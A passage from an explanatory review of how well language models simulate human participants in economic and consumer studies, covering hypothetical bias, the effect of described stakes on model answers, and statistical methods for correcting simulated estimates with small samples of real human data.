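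These figures combine buyers and non-buyers, so the problem with comparing the two groups doesn't affect them. An agent trained on such customers could learn to keep pitching to people who want to leave, and would get little practice at recognising them. Chen did not train an agent, so this is a prediction.

Tests of customer-service agents support the same conclusion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that agents completed 63.6% of tasks with human users and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated users volunteered all the relevant information at the start and never became properly frustrated. According to Chen, the human users were playing assigned roles, so the study tested whether simulated users are too cooperative, not whether they make the same decisions as people with something at stake.

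Chen's single-author study covers one service, in a setting where parents often refuse indirectly. A model assigned all the scores, and no one has yet checked them against human judgement. Chen did rescore 150 conversations with another company's model, and the difference between buyers and non-buyers was slightly larger. The method can compare only messages that real customers sent, so it misses the point at which a customer stopped replying. The study may therefore understate how much more persistent the simulated customers are.

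Chen used real payments only to sort the customers into two groups. The models wrote messages and did not predict who would pay.

### Purchase intentions without purchases

The best-known success with simulated consumers was in reproducing people's stated intent to buy, not their actual purchases. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the consumer-goods company Colgate-Palmolive and at PyMC Labs, compared simulated consumers with 57 surveys about personal care products. In those surveys, 9,300 people each looked at a description of a hypothetical product and rated how likely they were to buy it, from 1 to 5.

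The models nearly always answered 3 when the team asked for a number. So the team let each simulated consumer answer in a sentence or two, and measured how similar the answer was to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. Suppose the similarities are 0.30, 0.32, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.40. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.10, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0%, 7%, 20%, 40% and 33% for ratings 1 to 5. The average rating, weighted by these probabilities, is 4.0.

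With this method, the simulated ratings reached 90% of the highest correlation possible with the human data. The team estimated that ceiling by repeatedly splitting the human participants in half and correlating the two halves' average ratings for the 57 products. For example, if the halves correlated at 0.7, a score of 90% would mean that the simulated and human ratings correlated at 0.63.

This is an impressive imitation of a survey, but even as an imitation it should be treated with caution. Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the statements may work less well on others. The human ratings also varied little between products, with an average of 4.0 and a standard deviation across products of only about 0.1.

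One of their tests also shows, as Li and Ji found, that a realistic spread of answers can hide a loss of useful information. When the team left age, income and other traits out of the prompt, one model's ratings matched the overall spread of human ratings even better. The model's answers resembled those of a typical, enthusiastic survey participant, but they distinguished less well between products, and their correlation with the human ranking of products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%.

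The simulated consumers rated unattractive products more harshly than real consumers did. Maier and colleagues suggest that this could help companies choose between ideas, and it might, since people tend to be too positive in such surveys. Only sales figures could show whether the harsher ratings are more accurate. Maier and colleagues warn that simulated consumers can't fully capture real purchasing, which also depends on things like budgets and exposure to marketing.

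*Pay What LLM Wants* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025) also relies on stated preferences. It simulated 522 South Koreans who had answered questions about an art exhibition and a concert. Participants said whether they would attend at the normal price, whether they would attend if they could choose the price, and how much they would pay. In a real pay-what-you-want sale, customers pay the price they choose, but these situations were hypothetical and the paper describes no payment. The paper still describes the choices as economic decisions and contrasts them with attitude surveys, where people can give idealistic answers.

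Even with 65 facts about each person, the models got all of that person's answers right less than 5% of the time. The test is strict, since an amount off by a single won counts as wrong. The models were right 57% to 81% of the time on the simpler question of whether someone would attend at a price of their own choosing. Their amounts also clustered around a few prices, while people's varied widely.

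### Receipts and newer models

*TwinStore* (2026) compares simulated shopping trips with real receipts from weeks withheld from the simulation. It measures realism by training a program, called a classifier, to tell simulated receipts from real ones. Given one of each, the classifier initially picked out the simulated receipt 80% to 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After calibration, this fell to 56% to 62%. The same kind of classifier could tell a household's earlier receipts from its later ones 52% of the time, so the calibrated trips were close to realistic.

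Realistic baskets would be useful for predicting what a shop needs to stock, but they are weaker evidence about how customers would respond to a new price.

Other projects put purchase records into the persona. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) describes customers of the clothing chain H&M by how often they bought, what they usually paid and which products they chose. GPT-5-mini then estimates how likely each customer is to buy an item, such as a pair of jeans at ten prices from $11.99 to $19.99. *Large Behavior Model* (2026) also uses transaction data, because customers' questionnaire answers often differ from what they buy.

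Few of these comparisons involve both a real consequence and a recent model.

| Study | What people did | Real consequence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Ji | Searched pages of numbers | Effort, and trees planted | GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude 3 Haiku |
| Choi, Young and Ferrara | Rated willingness to share | None | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Grok-4.1-fast, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo-3.1 and others |
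| Chen | Paid for a service or did not | Money | Claude (version not given), DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Maier and colleagues | Rated likelihood of buying | None | GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-flash |
| Choi, Park and colleagues | Named a price | None described | GPT-4o, Llama-3.2-90B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
| *TwinStore* | Bought groceries and other goods | Money | Vision–language models |

Li and Ji's models were lightweight when they were new, and much stronger ones have replaced them. None of the named models in the table is among the best of late 2026, so Li and Ji's figures for the link between belief and action may not apply to those. The problem isn't limited to the oldest and smallest models, since GPT-5.1 and the other newer models in the misinformation study still exaggerated a similar link when their answers were averaged. But that study measured only intentions. A stronger model might do better on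 the tree-planting task if its answers reflected that most people's patience with pages of numbers has little to do with their views on the climate.

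## Tests that change the stakes described to the model

If simulated participants answer as people do when nothing is at stake, the simplest remedy would be to tell the model that the stakes are real. Researchers have tried removing the payment from a prompt, offering money for correct answers and multiplying the sums by a thousand. No one appears to have shown that such changes move a model's answers away from what people say they would do and closer to what they actually do.

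### Consistency with and without payment

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, reviewed 12 published experiments on language models. Four described a payment scheme in the prompt, six did not, and two did so only for some tasks. To test whether describing payment matters, the team gave four models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and small versions of Llama and Qwen) 25 rounds of an investment task. In each round, the model divided 100 points between two assets, which had equal chances of being the only one to pay out. The dollar return per point changed from round to round. In a second task, the model divided the points between itself and a stranger.

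The team scored the choices with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a set of choices fits a single stable ranking of outcomes. A score of 1 means that the choices contain no contradictions. Suppose a point returns $2 in asset A and $1 in asset B, and an investor puts 20 points in A and 80 in B. She will get $40 if A pays out and $80 if B does. In a later round the returns are swapped, and she puts 80 points in A and 20 in B, so she will get $80 if A pays out and $40 if B does. These choices contradict each other, because in each round she could have had the other round's outcome for only 80 of her 100 points. The contradiction disappears if both budgets shrink to 80% of their size, so her CCEI is 0.80.

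Removing the payment scheme hardly changed the scores. The clearest effect was a drop of 0.004 for GPT-4o in the investment task. Multiplying the stakes lowered scores substantially for only one model, Qwen.

| Qwen's average CCEI | Original stakes | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 0.980 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.802 |
| Sharing with a stranger | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.968 | 0.935 |

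This version of Qwen is small and may simply handle longer numbers less well, which would have nothing to do with money.

The two versions of the investment prompt also differed in more than payment. The unpaid version dropped the payment rule and replaced an instruction to maximise the payoff with one to choose what the model liked most. Both versions still described returns in dollars.

The main limitation is that the CCEI measures consistency, while hypothetical bias mostly concerns amounts. Someone who always keeps every point and someone who always splits them evenly can both score 1. A model could therefore become much more selfish when the prompt mentions payment without its score changing.

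### Offering more money

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers and counting the zeros in a table. They varied whether the prompt offered $0.50 per correct answer and whether it told the model it was a human participant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| | No payment | $0.50 per correct answer |
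|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant" | 68.6% | 68.6% |

The offer made no detectable difference with either prompt. Belotti and colleagues suggest using this result to catch people who let a chatbot do their paid online tasks, since human performance should respond to the money.

The experiment is a weak test of imitation, though, because all the prompts told the model to solve each task "as accurately as possible". This instruction discouraged the careless mistakes that a good imitation of a bored, unpaid participant would make.

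The size of the described stakes can strongly affect a model's choices. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this doesn't change the players' best strategies, because the penalties keep the same proportions.

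The models' cooperation rates changed substantially, often in opposite directions. When no penalty was larger than 1, all five models cooperated more after the instruction "You are selfish" than after "You are cooperative". The size of the stakes also affects how much people cooperate, but Han and colleagues describe such effects as usually modest. A simulated participant that changes its answer when the prize rises from £1 to £1,000 may be reacting to the digits in a way no human would.

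### What a described payment can do

The model receives none of the rewards described in the prompt, as with the simulated £97 lottery. Wang, Yao and colleagues add that incentives are meant to stop people from misreporting their preferences, and a model may have no preferences to misreport.

A model can still learn from a sentence about payment that the person it is imitating took part in a paid experiment. If it was trained on the results of such experiments, it could adjust its answer accordingly. The tests above can't show whether models do this, because they mostly measured the models' own performance. A model may correctly predict that an offer of 50 cents would change a student's accuracy even if the offer doesn't change its own.

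### Changing one detail changes the others

Even if a model uses the information about stakes, adding it may also change what the model assumes about the rest of the situation. For example, Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, told GPT-4o-mini the current price of a supermarket product and asked it to fill in what the customer had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained before the product expired. All three values rose with the stated price.

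In an experiment on people, random assignment keeps the price unrelated to the participants' backgrounds, because the participants and their shopping histories exist before anyone picks a price. A simulated customer exists only in the prompt, and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out. If cola costs twice as much as usual, the model may place the customer in an expensive shop where everything costs more, which makes the price seem less off-putting. Across 40 products, the share of people who said they would buy fell as the price rose, while the simulated share first rose and then fell.

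Gui and Toubia's explanation is that the prompt leaves open which of two questions the model should answer:

P(purchase | do(price)) or P(purchase | price).

The chance of a purchase when a researcher sets the price differs from the chance when the price merely happens to be at that level. A model that gives the same answer for both must therefore get one of them wrong, however capable it is.

Adding details to the prompt helps only up to a point. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the competitor's price. In another test, Gui and Toubia gradually expanded the persona from 14 characteristics to 30, and the errors first shrank and then grew.

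The same argument applies to a sentence such as "you will really be paid". Since it is mostly economists who pay participants according to their choices, adding the sentence to a dictator game might turn an imagined online questionnaire into an economics laboratory, with students as participants, more anonymity and a larger sum to divide. Any of these could change how much the simulated person gives. The word "really" might even suggest that participants had reason to doubt the promise. The difference

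E[Y | the prompt says real] − E[Y | the prompt says hypothetical]

would then combine the effect of the stakes with the effects of everything else the sentence implies. Gui and Toubia varied prices rather than stakes, so the size of this problem for payment is unknown.

One proposed remedy is to describe the experiment to the model, including that the researchers chose the price at random and the range they chose it from. This reduced the error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. However, the improved prompt also told the model to act as an expert in predicting customers instead of as a customer, so some of the gain may have come from switching from imitation to forecasting. A similar prompt for stakes could explain that researchers randomly assigned participants to real or imaginary money, and that this participant got real money.

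### Which way the answers lean

Instructions from real experiments usually describe real stakes, so they offer a rough test of whether describing the stakes is enough for a model to predict what people do. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions for 94 standard dictator games and asked how 1,000 people would choose. One set, for example, told participants to take what they wanted from an envelope containing ten $1 bills. Across the games, people gave away 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of the 94 games.

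For 41 of the games, the team could also compare how many people gave particular amounts.

| Share given away | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| Everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

The extra people giving everything would by themselves raise average giving by 13 percentage points, about as much as the whole error across the 94 games. Capraro and colleagues had no matching set of hypothetical answers, so they couldn't establish whether GPT-4 was predicting what people would say instead of what they would do. The size of the error is consistent with that explanation, because hypothetical stakes raised giving by a similar amount in the €5 dictator game. But if inattentive people with imaginary money fall back on an equal split, a prediction of their answers should contain more equal splits, and GPT-4 predicted fewer. The scoring may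 have contributed to the shortage, because the team spread vague predictions evenly over several amounts.

Later work has mostly measured what models choose for themselves. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) report that most of the eight models they tested typically split the money equally, whereas people give away about 28%. Gemini became more generous as the sum grew, while people tend to become less generous. It also gave away far more when the currency was written as "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin".

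Models don't lean towards kindness in every game. In Wang, Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o gave away exactly half in every dictator game, but Qwen contributed less than people do to a shared project. As the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-4o always accepted as little as $1 out of $100. People demand more, so in this game the model was less concerned with fairness than they are.

In a study of home heating, simulated respondents leaned towards environmentally friendly choices. *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models* (Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar, 2025) used a survey of 561 people in the UK, who chose between a gas boiler, a hydrogen-ready boiler and a heat pump, and between different amounts of insulation and other improvements. The study tested Llama 3.1, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, none of which is current. The simulated respondents chose gas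 boilers less often than the real ones did, and more often chose at least one improvement.

The survey answers were also hypothetical, and respondents may have exaggerated how green they were. If so, the simulations were even further from what people would install than from what they said. If respondents instead understated their willingness to change, the simulations might be closer to real purchases than the survey was. Only records of what people installed could show which happened.

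When the prompt included none of a person's earlier choices, adding the person's environmental values and similar statements made all four models less accurate at predicting the next choice. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 47% to 43%, and Mistral's from 41% to 27%. As in the climate simulations, the models may have overestimated how closely people's choices follow their values. Showing DeepSeek-R1 the person's previous five choices instead of these statements raised its accuracy to 77%, compared with 60% for a conventional statistical model.

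### Proposed causes

Researchers have offered three overlapping explanations for these leanings. Models may repeat what people write about themselves, favour answers that others would approve of, or give more agreeable answers because of instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. Capraro and colleagues suggest both the training text and the human feedback used in tuning as causes, but say the mechanism is hard to establish. Wang, Pawlak and Sivakumar say the bias against gas boilers "may arise" from training models to align with socially desirable traits. Einwiller and colleagues call the possible explanations for the equal splits "numerous and difficult to isolate".

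Experiments support the narrower claim that models copy human behaviour they read about. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and a larger version of Qwen about two invented currencies of equal value, the Tenit and the Tana. When the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models were more likely to choose a guaranteed sum in Tenits over a lottery that paid in either currency. The preference weakened as it became more expensive, but did not disappear.

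The models also favoured Tenits after reading that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, the choice anyone should make if the currencies are worth the same. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih had models read scientific papers about loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. The models showed more loss aversion after reading papers that reported stronger loss aversion, even though the papers described it as a bias.

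These experiments make it plausible that a model trained on many accounts of generous people would give generous answers. But they put the text in the prompt, not in the training data, so they don't show that training text caused the errors in the dictator games. They also suggest that warning a model about hypothetical bias may encourage it to reproduce the bias, because the warning describes the bias.

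The review *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) concludes that later training can systematically move models' answers away from those of real people. Instructions given after training also affect the answers. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiments, several companies' models became more generous when a one-line instruction was replaced with the long one that DeepSeek uses for its own chatbot. Researchers could measure how much of the generosity comes from later training by giving the same games to a model before and after that training. The studies of dictator games and heating choices described here did not make that comparison.

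### A model's own words and choices

Several studies report that models themselves say one thing and do another. *Alignment Revisited*, which pairs 23 general questions with specific scenarios, measures this gap as

D = |P(principle | scenario) − P(principle)|,

where P(principle) is how often a model endorses a principle across ten rewordings of the general question, and P(principle | scenario) is how often it follows that principle in the scenarios. If a model endorses a principle 80% of the time and follows it 43% of the time, D is 0.37. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

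Some of these differences may not be contradictions. For example, one general question is whether people care more about looks than money when choosing a partner. In the scenario, the model plays Peter and chooses between two women. A model could consistently believe that most people care more about looks but that Peter doesn't.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the two kinds of question more carefully. They turned statements from personality questionnaires into claims about the advice a model tends to give, then wrote situations in which a user needs such advice. In one, a cheap trip to Iceland is on sale for five more minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option in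 more than half of the situations.

That comparison depends on the choice of situations, since the team used only those on which people disagreed. A cautious adviser could reasonably recommend acting quickly in many of them. The stronger evidence is that the models' self-ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also reports a mismatch between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) finds that models' self-ratings on a standard personality test are stable but don't predict the models' behaviour.

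The "revealed" choices in *Alignment Revisited* and in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study are also answers to written scenarios, and the model loses nothing by giving bad advice about Iceland. More importantly, the studies measure a model's own inconsistency, which is little evidence of whether it can reproduce other people's. An inconsistent model might accurately predict that people promise £60 and give £47, while a consistent one might wrongly predict that they give the full £60. The studies are still a good reason not to rely on a model's description of itself.

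### The missing experiment

To test whether describing real stakes works, researchers would need human answers under real and hypothetical stakes, and simulated answers to prompts describing each. The invented figures below show the average percentage given away in a dictator game.

| | Hypothetical stakes | Real stakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Model A | 40% | 40% | 0 |
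| Model B | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Model C | 50% | 40% | −10 points |

The usual comparison with questionnaire answers covers only the first column, where Models A and B both look perfect. The second column shows that Model A's answers do not change with the stakes. Model C's estimates of giving change with the stakes exactly as people's giving does, but they are ten points too high in both cases.

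No published experiment appears to have covered all four combinations of human and simulated answers with real and hypothetical stakes. Belotti and colleagues came close by varying both the described payment and the human persona, but they had no human participants. Wang, Yao and colleagues compared their models with people, but only on the prompts that described a payment.

Human data already exist for some tasks, since studies of hypothetical bias conventionally include a paid group, according to *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021). *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2020) compared paid and hypothetical groups on choices between earlier and later payments and found no difference, so researchers would also need a task in which people answer differently when the stakes are real. The experiment in which participants could pay to prevent electric shocks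 is an obvious candidate, but its results may be in a model's training data, so new or unpublished human data would be safer.

The human groups would need to be fairly large. If the percentage people give has a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups of 200 would measure the human gap with a standard error of

25 × √(2/200) = 2.5 points.

That is precise enough to detect a ten-point gap but not a three-point one. Testing whether a model also reproduces the bias in a treatment effect would require four human groups. With 200 people in each, the standard error would rise to 3.5 points.

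Researchers could easily repeat the simulated half with many wordings. Some prompts could explain the random assignment, as Gui and Toubia recommend, and others could ask for a forecast instead of one person's answer. Researchers should also include prompts that change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the envelope. If that changes giving as much as the promise of payment does, the model is probably reacting to the wording rather than the stakes.

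## How the two errors combine and what real-stakes data can correct

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers have to combine two separate comparisons: real choices with stated answers, and stated answers with simulated ones. The gaps fit together exactly:

simulated answer = real choice + hypothetical bias + imitation error.

In Alice's case, £58 = £47 + £13 − £2.

### When a worse imitation makes a better prediction

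Suppose three other models simulate Alice, who says she would give £60 but actually gives £47. Model X outputs £60, which matches her stated answer but is £13 above her real gift. Model Y outputs £50 and Model Z outputs £70. Both miss her stated answer by £10, so they score the same in the usual test. But Model Y's error cancels most of the hypothetical bias, so its output is only £3 above her real gift, while Model Z's error adds to the bias, so its output is £23 above.

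The two errors would add up in the home-heating survey if people exaggerated how green they were, and they may partly cancel for the simulated consumers of Maier and colleagues, who were harsher on unattractive products. But nobody can count on the errors cancelling. Replacing Model Y with Model X, for example, would improve the result on the questionnaire test but raise the error in predicting real gifts from £3 to £13.

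Treatment effects follow the same rule. In the charity example, the new appeal raised real giving by 5 percentage points and hypothetical giving by 15. A model that doubled the hypothetical effect would predict 30 points, made up of a real effect of 5, a hypothetical bias of 10 and an imitation error of 15. Multiplying by 0.56, the factor Hewitt and colleagues fitted to survey answers, would reduce the prediction to about 17 points. This removes most of the imitation error but none of the hypothetical bias.

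### What two correlations leave open

Correlations are harder to combine. Suppose that simulated answers correlate at 0.9 with stated answers, and that stated answers correlate at 0.4 with real choices. The correlation between simulated answers and real choices could then be anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.76, and is not necessarily the product of the two, 0.36.

To see why, put the simulated answers S, the stated answers A and the real choices R on scales with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split S and R into a part that follows A and a remainder that doesn't:

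S = r₁A + √(1 − r₁²) U

R = r₂A + √(1 − r₂²) V

Here r₁ is the correlation between simulated and stated answers, and r₂ the correlation between stated answers and real choices. The remainders U and V also have a standard deviation of 1, and neither correlates with A. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging gives

corr(S, R) = r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)) × corr(U, V).

Nothing in the two known correlations restricts corr(U, V), which can take any value from −1 to 1. The limits are therefore

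r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

or 0.36 ± 0.40 in this example.

The simple product is right only if the remainders are unrelated, and they could easily be related. A persona might include Alice's income, which limits what she actually gives but hardly affects what she writes on a questionnaire. If the model gives a lower answer because of her income, its departures from her stated answers will help to predict her gifts. The departures will make its predictions of gifts worse if the model exaggerates most for committed environmentalists and those people also fall furthest short of their promises.

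The next table keeps the correlation between stated answers and real choices at 0.4 and varies the quality of the imitation.

| Simulated with stated answers | Lowest possible correlation with real choices | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.59 | 0.99 |
| 0.90 | −0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

As a model imitates stated answers more closely, the range narrows towards 0.4. A model that copies those answers perfectly predicts behaviour exactly as well as the questionnaire does, so to do better, its predictions must differ from the stated answers.

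The two correlations guarantee a positive link between simulated answers and real choices only when r₁² + r₂² is greater than 1. In the example the sum is 0.97. Hewitt and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 for survey experiments, so effects on stated answers would have to correlate with effects on behaviour at more than 0.53 to guarantee a positive link. Both correlations must also be calculated across the same kind of unit, so researchers can't combine a correlation across products with one across people.

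The most useful extra data are real choices by people whom the model has also simulated, because they measure the missing correlation directly, without anyone having to answer a hypothetical question. If 100 such people produced a correlation of 0.36, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.52. With 400 people and the same correlation, it would run from about 0.27 to 0.44.

### Correcting an average with a small human sample

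A researcher who only wants to know an average can correct it even if the model predicts individuals badly. Suppose a charity simulates 10,000 people, whose gifts average $6.00. It also recruits 200 real people from the same population and simulates each of them. Their simulated gifts average $6.10, their stated gifts $5.50 and their actual gifts $3.00. The corrected estimate is the average of the 10,000 simulated gifts plus the average human-minus-simulated difference among the 200:

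- corrected to stated gifts: 6.00 + (5.50 − 6.10) = $5.40
- corrected to actual gifts: 6.00 + (3.00 − 6.10) = $2.90

Both results are ten cents below what the 200 people themselves said or gave. According to the model, these 200 are slightly more generous than the wider population, and the correction allows for that. (In practice the charity might ask each half of the group for only one kind of gift.)

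Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, explain why the model's own bias drops out. If f(X) is the model's prediction for a person with traits X, and Y is what the person does, then

E[f(X)] + E[Y − f(X)] = E[Y].

A model that is $3 too high for everyone raises the first term by $3 and lowers the second by $3, so the error cancels. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) extends it to randomised experiments, with estimates of treatment effects that are unbiased even in small samples. Unbiased estimates are right on average over many samples, but any single corrected estimate can still be wrong.

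The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the human data measured. Correcting with data on stated gifts removes the 60-cent imitation error. Correcting with data on actual gifts removes both that error and the hypothetical bias, $3.10 in all, without needing the stated gifts. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, call human subjects the "gold standard" against which to correct a model. In their test, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, the human data were decisions in moral dilemmas, so correcting to them gives a better estimate of what people say about dilemmas.

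The correction is necessary even when a model is highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but its mistakes depended on the traits under study. Analysing its labels as if they were human data biased the estimate by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

### How much the simulated answers add

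The charity could have ignored the model and reported the $3.00 that its 200 people gave. The model is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more precise. When the simulated sample is very large and the predictions are on the right scale, Wei and Zhu's approximation for the effective sample size is

n / (1 − R²),

where n is the number of people and R² is the share of the variation in their outcomes that the model predicts.

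Here too, simulated gifts can match stated gifts closely but predict actual gifts poorly. If they correlate at 0.9 with stated gifts, R² is 0.81, and 200 people combined with the simulation estimate the average stated gift as precisely as about 1,050 people would alone. If they correlate at only 0.36 with actual gifts, R² is 0.13, and the same combination estimates the average actual gift as precisely as about 230 people would. The simulation would therefore replace about 850 interviews about hypothetical gifts, but only about 30 observations of real donors.

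Poorly scaled predictions can even make an estimate less precise. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of the correction that gives the model a weight, λ:

corrected average = human average − λ × (simulated average for the 200 − simulated average for the 10,000).

With λ = 1, the corrected gift is $2.90 as before. With λ = 0, the model has no influence and the estimate is $3.00. Researchers choose the value of λ that minimises random error, so in a reasonably large sample a useless model should do little harm to the estimate.

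Van Loon and Kanopka's software also calculates how to divide a budget between human and simulated participants. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (2026) gives an example with a $5,000 budget, where each human response costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, each simulated under both conditions. The expected standard error is 0.043, compared with 0.060 for 1,000 people and no model. Reaching 0.043 with people alone would take about 1,900 of them. But the example uses invented data, in which the predictions correlate with the outcomes at about 0.64 in one condition and 0.77 in the other.

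The gains with real data have been much smaller. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275. In Wei and Zhu's tests on 83 outcomes from two large American surveys, the best language models raised the effective sample size by less than 3% on average, while conventional statistical models trained on people's survey answers raised it by about 7% to 12%. A 3% gain on 1,000 interviews saves 30 interviews, or $150 at $5 each.

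Language models are more useful for a new question, when there are no earlier answers to train on. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional model trained on nearly 1,000 answers. The savings could also be larger with real stakes, because real choices are expensive to collect. In the electric-shock experiment, a single participant could leave with £200, so using even slightly fewer participants would pay for many simulated ones.

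### What the correction assumes

The 200 people and the 10,000 personas must represent the same population. If the charity recruited students and simulated the whole country, the correction would fix the model's errors for students only. Wei and Zhu add that the method can't repair a biased human sample. If generous people were more likely to join the study, the corrected average would still be too high.

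The model's predictions also can't depend on the answers used to correct them. A researcher can break this rule without noticing by trying many prompts and keeping the one that best matches the 200 people. Such choices can change the results considerably. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) repeated a published simulation with 66 defensible combinations of model, settings and prompt, and the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. In a separate test of 252 combinations, those that did well on one measure, such as ranking participants, often did badly on another, such as reproducing the spread of answers.

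It is safest to finalize the simulation before looking at the human answers, or to tune it on one group and correct it with another.

### Correcting effects, including untested ones

Real-stakes data from only one condition can't correct a simulated treatment effect. Suppose simulated gifts average $6.00 with a charity's old appeal and $7.50 with its new one, but real people who see the old appeal give an average of $3.00. Subtracting the $3.00 overestimate from both simulated averages leaves the estimated effect at $1.50. To find out whether the real effect is $1.50 or 20 cents, the charity must show each appeal to some real people and correct each average separately.

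Some methods change the level of the predictions and deliberately keep their order. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* adjusts simulated purchase probabilities with the formula

log-odds(corrected) = a + b × log-odds(simulated),

where b is positive. With a = −1 and b = 1, for example, a 60% chance of buying becomes 36% and a 40% chance becomes 20%. This works well if the model exaggerates but ranks customers and prices correctly. If it ranks them wrongly, they stay in the wrong order. Chen argues that simulated customers fail for particular people, those whose interest declines, and no common adjustment can pick them out.

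Simulation can reduce the number of participants needed, but it can't replace the experiment if every new appeal needs its own real test. Companies would rather learn a correction from past experiments and apply it to treatments they haven't tried. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, set out when this is valid. They treat the simulated outcome as a surrogate, as medical researchers do when they measure blood pressure instead of waiting for heart attacks. A researcher uses past data to estimate the average human outcome for each combination of personal traits and simulated outcome, then uses those averages to convert new simulated outcomes into predicted human ones.

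This requires two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know a person's traits and simulated outcome, knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their real outcome. Comparability means that the relation between simulated and human outcomes stays the same in the new setting.

Hypothetical bias can easily violate the first condition. The earlier flu message about a dose waiting at the pharmacy could lead to more vaccinations than the other message, even if both produce the same simulated intention. Researchers can look for such failures in past experiments, but a correction that works for past treatments may still fail for a new one.

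Persson and colleagues tested the approach on headlines from the website Upworthy. In 417 experiments, real visitors saw one of two headlines for the same article, only one of which was a question. GPT-4o-mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times. The team averaged these predictions, then corrected the averages using human clicks from other Upworthy experiments.

| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
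|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.116 | 100% |
| Uncorrected predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Linear correction | −0.056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |

The last two methods can learn curved relations between predictions and clicks. Their corrected effects are still about a third smaller than the human effect. Persson and colleagues conclude that the methods close the gap because the remaining difference is within sampling error, which is a generous reading. The result does show that data on real behaviour can improve predictions of it, although a click takes a visitor only a moment.

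The raw Upworthy predictions were also too small, whereas simulated effects in survey experiments have tended to be too large. Multiplying them by 0.56 would have cut the Upworthy predictions from 39% of the human effect to 22%. A correction factor from one setting can therefore increase the error in another.

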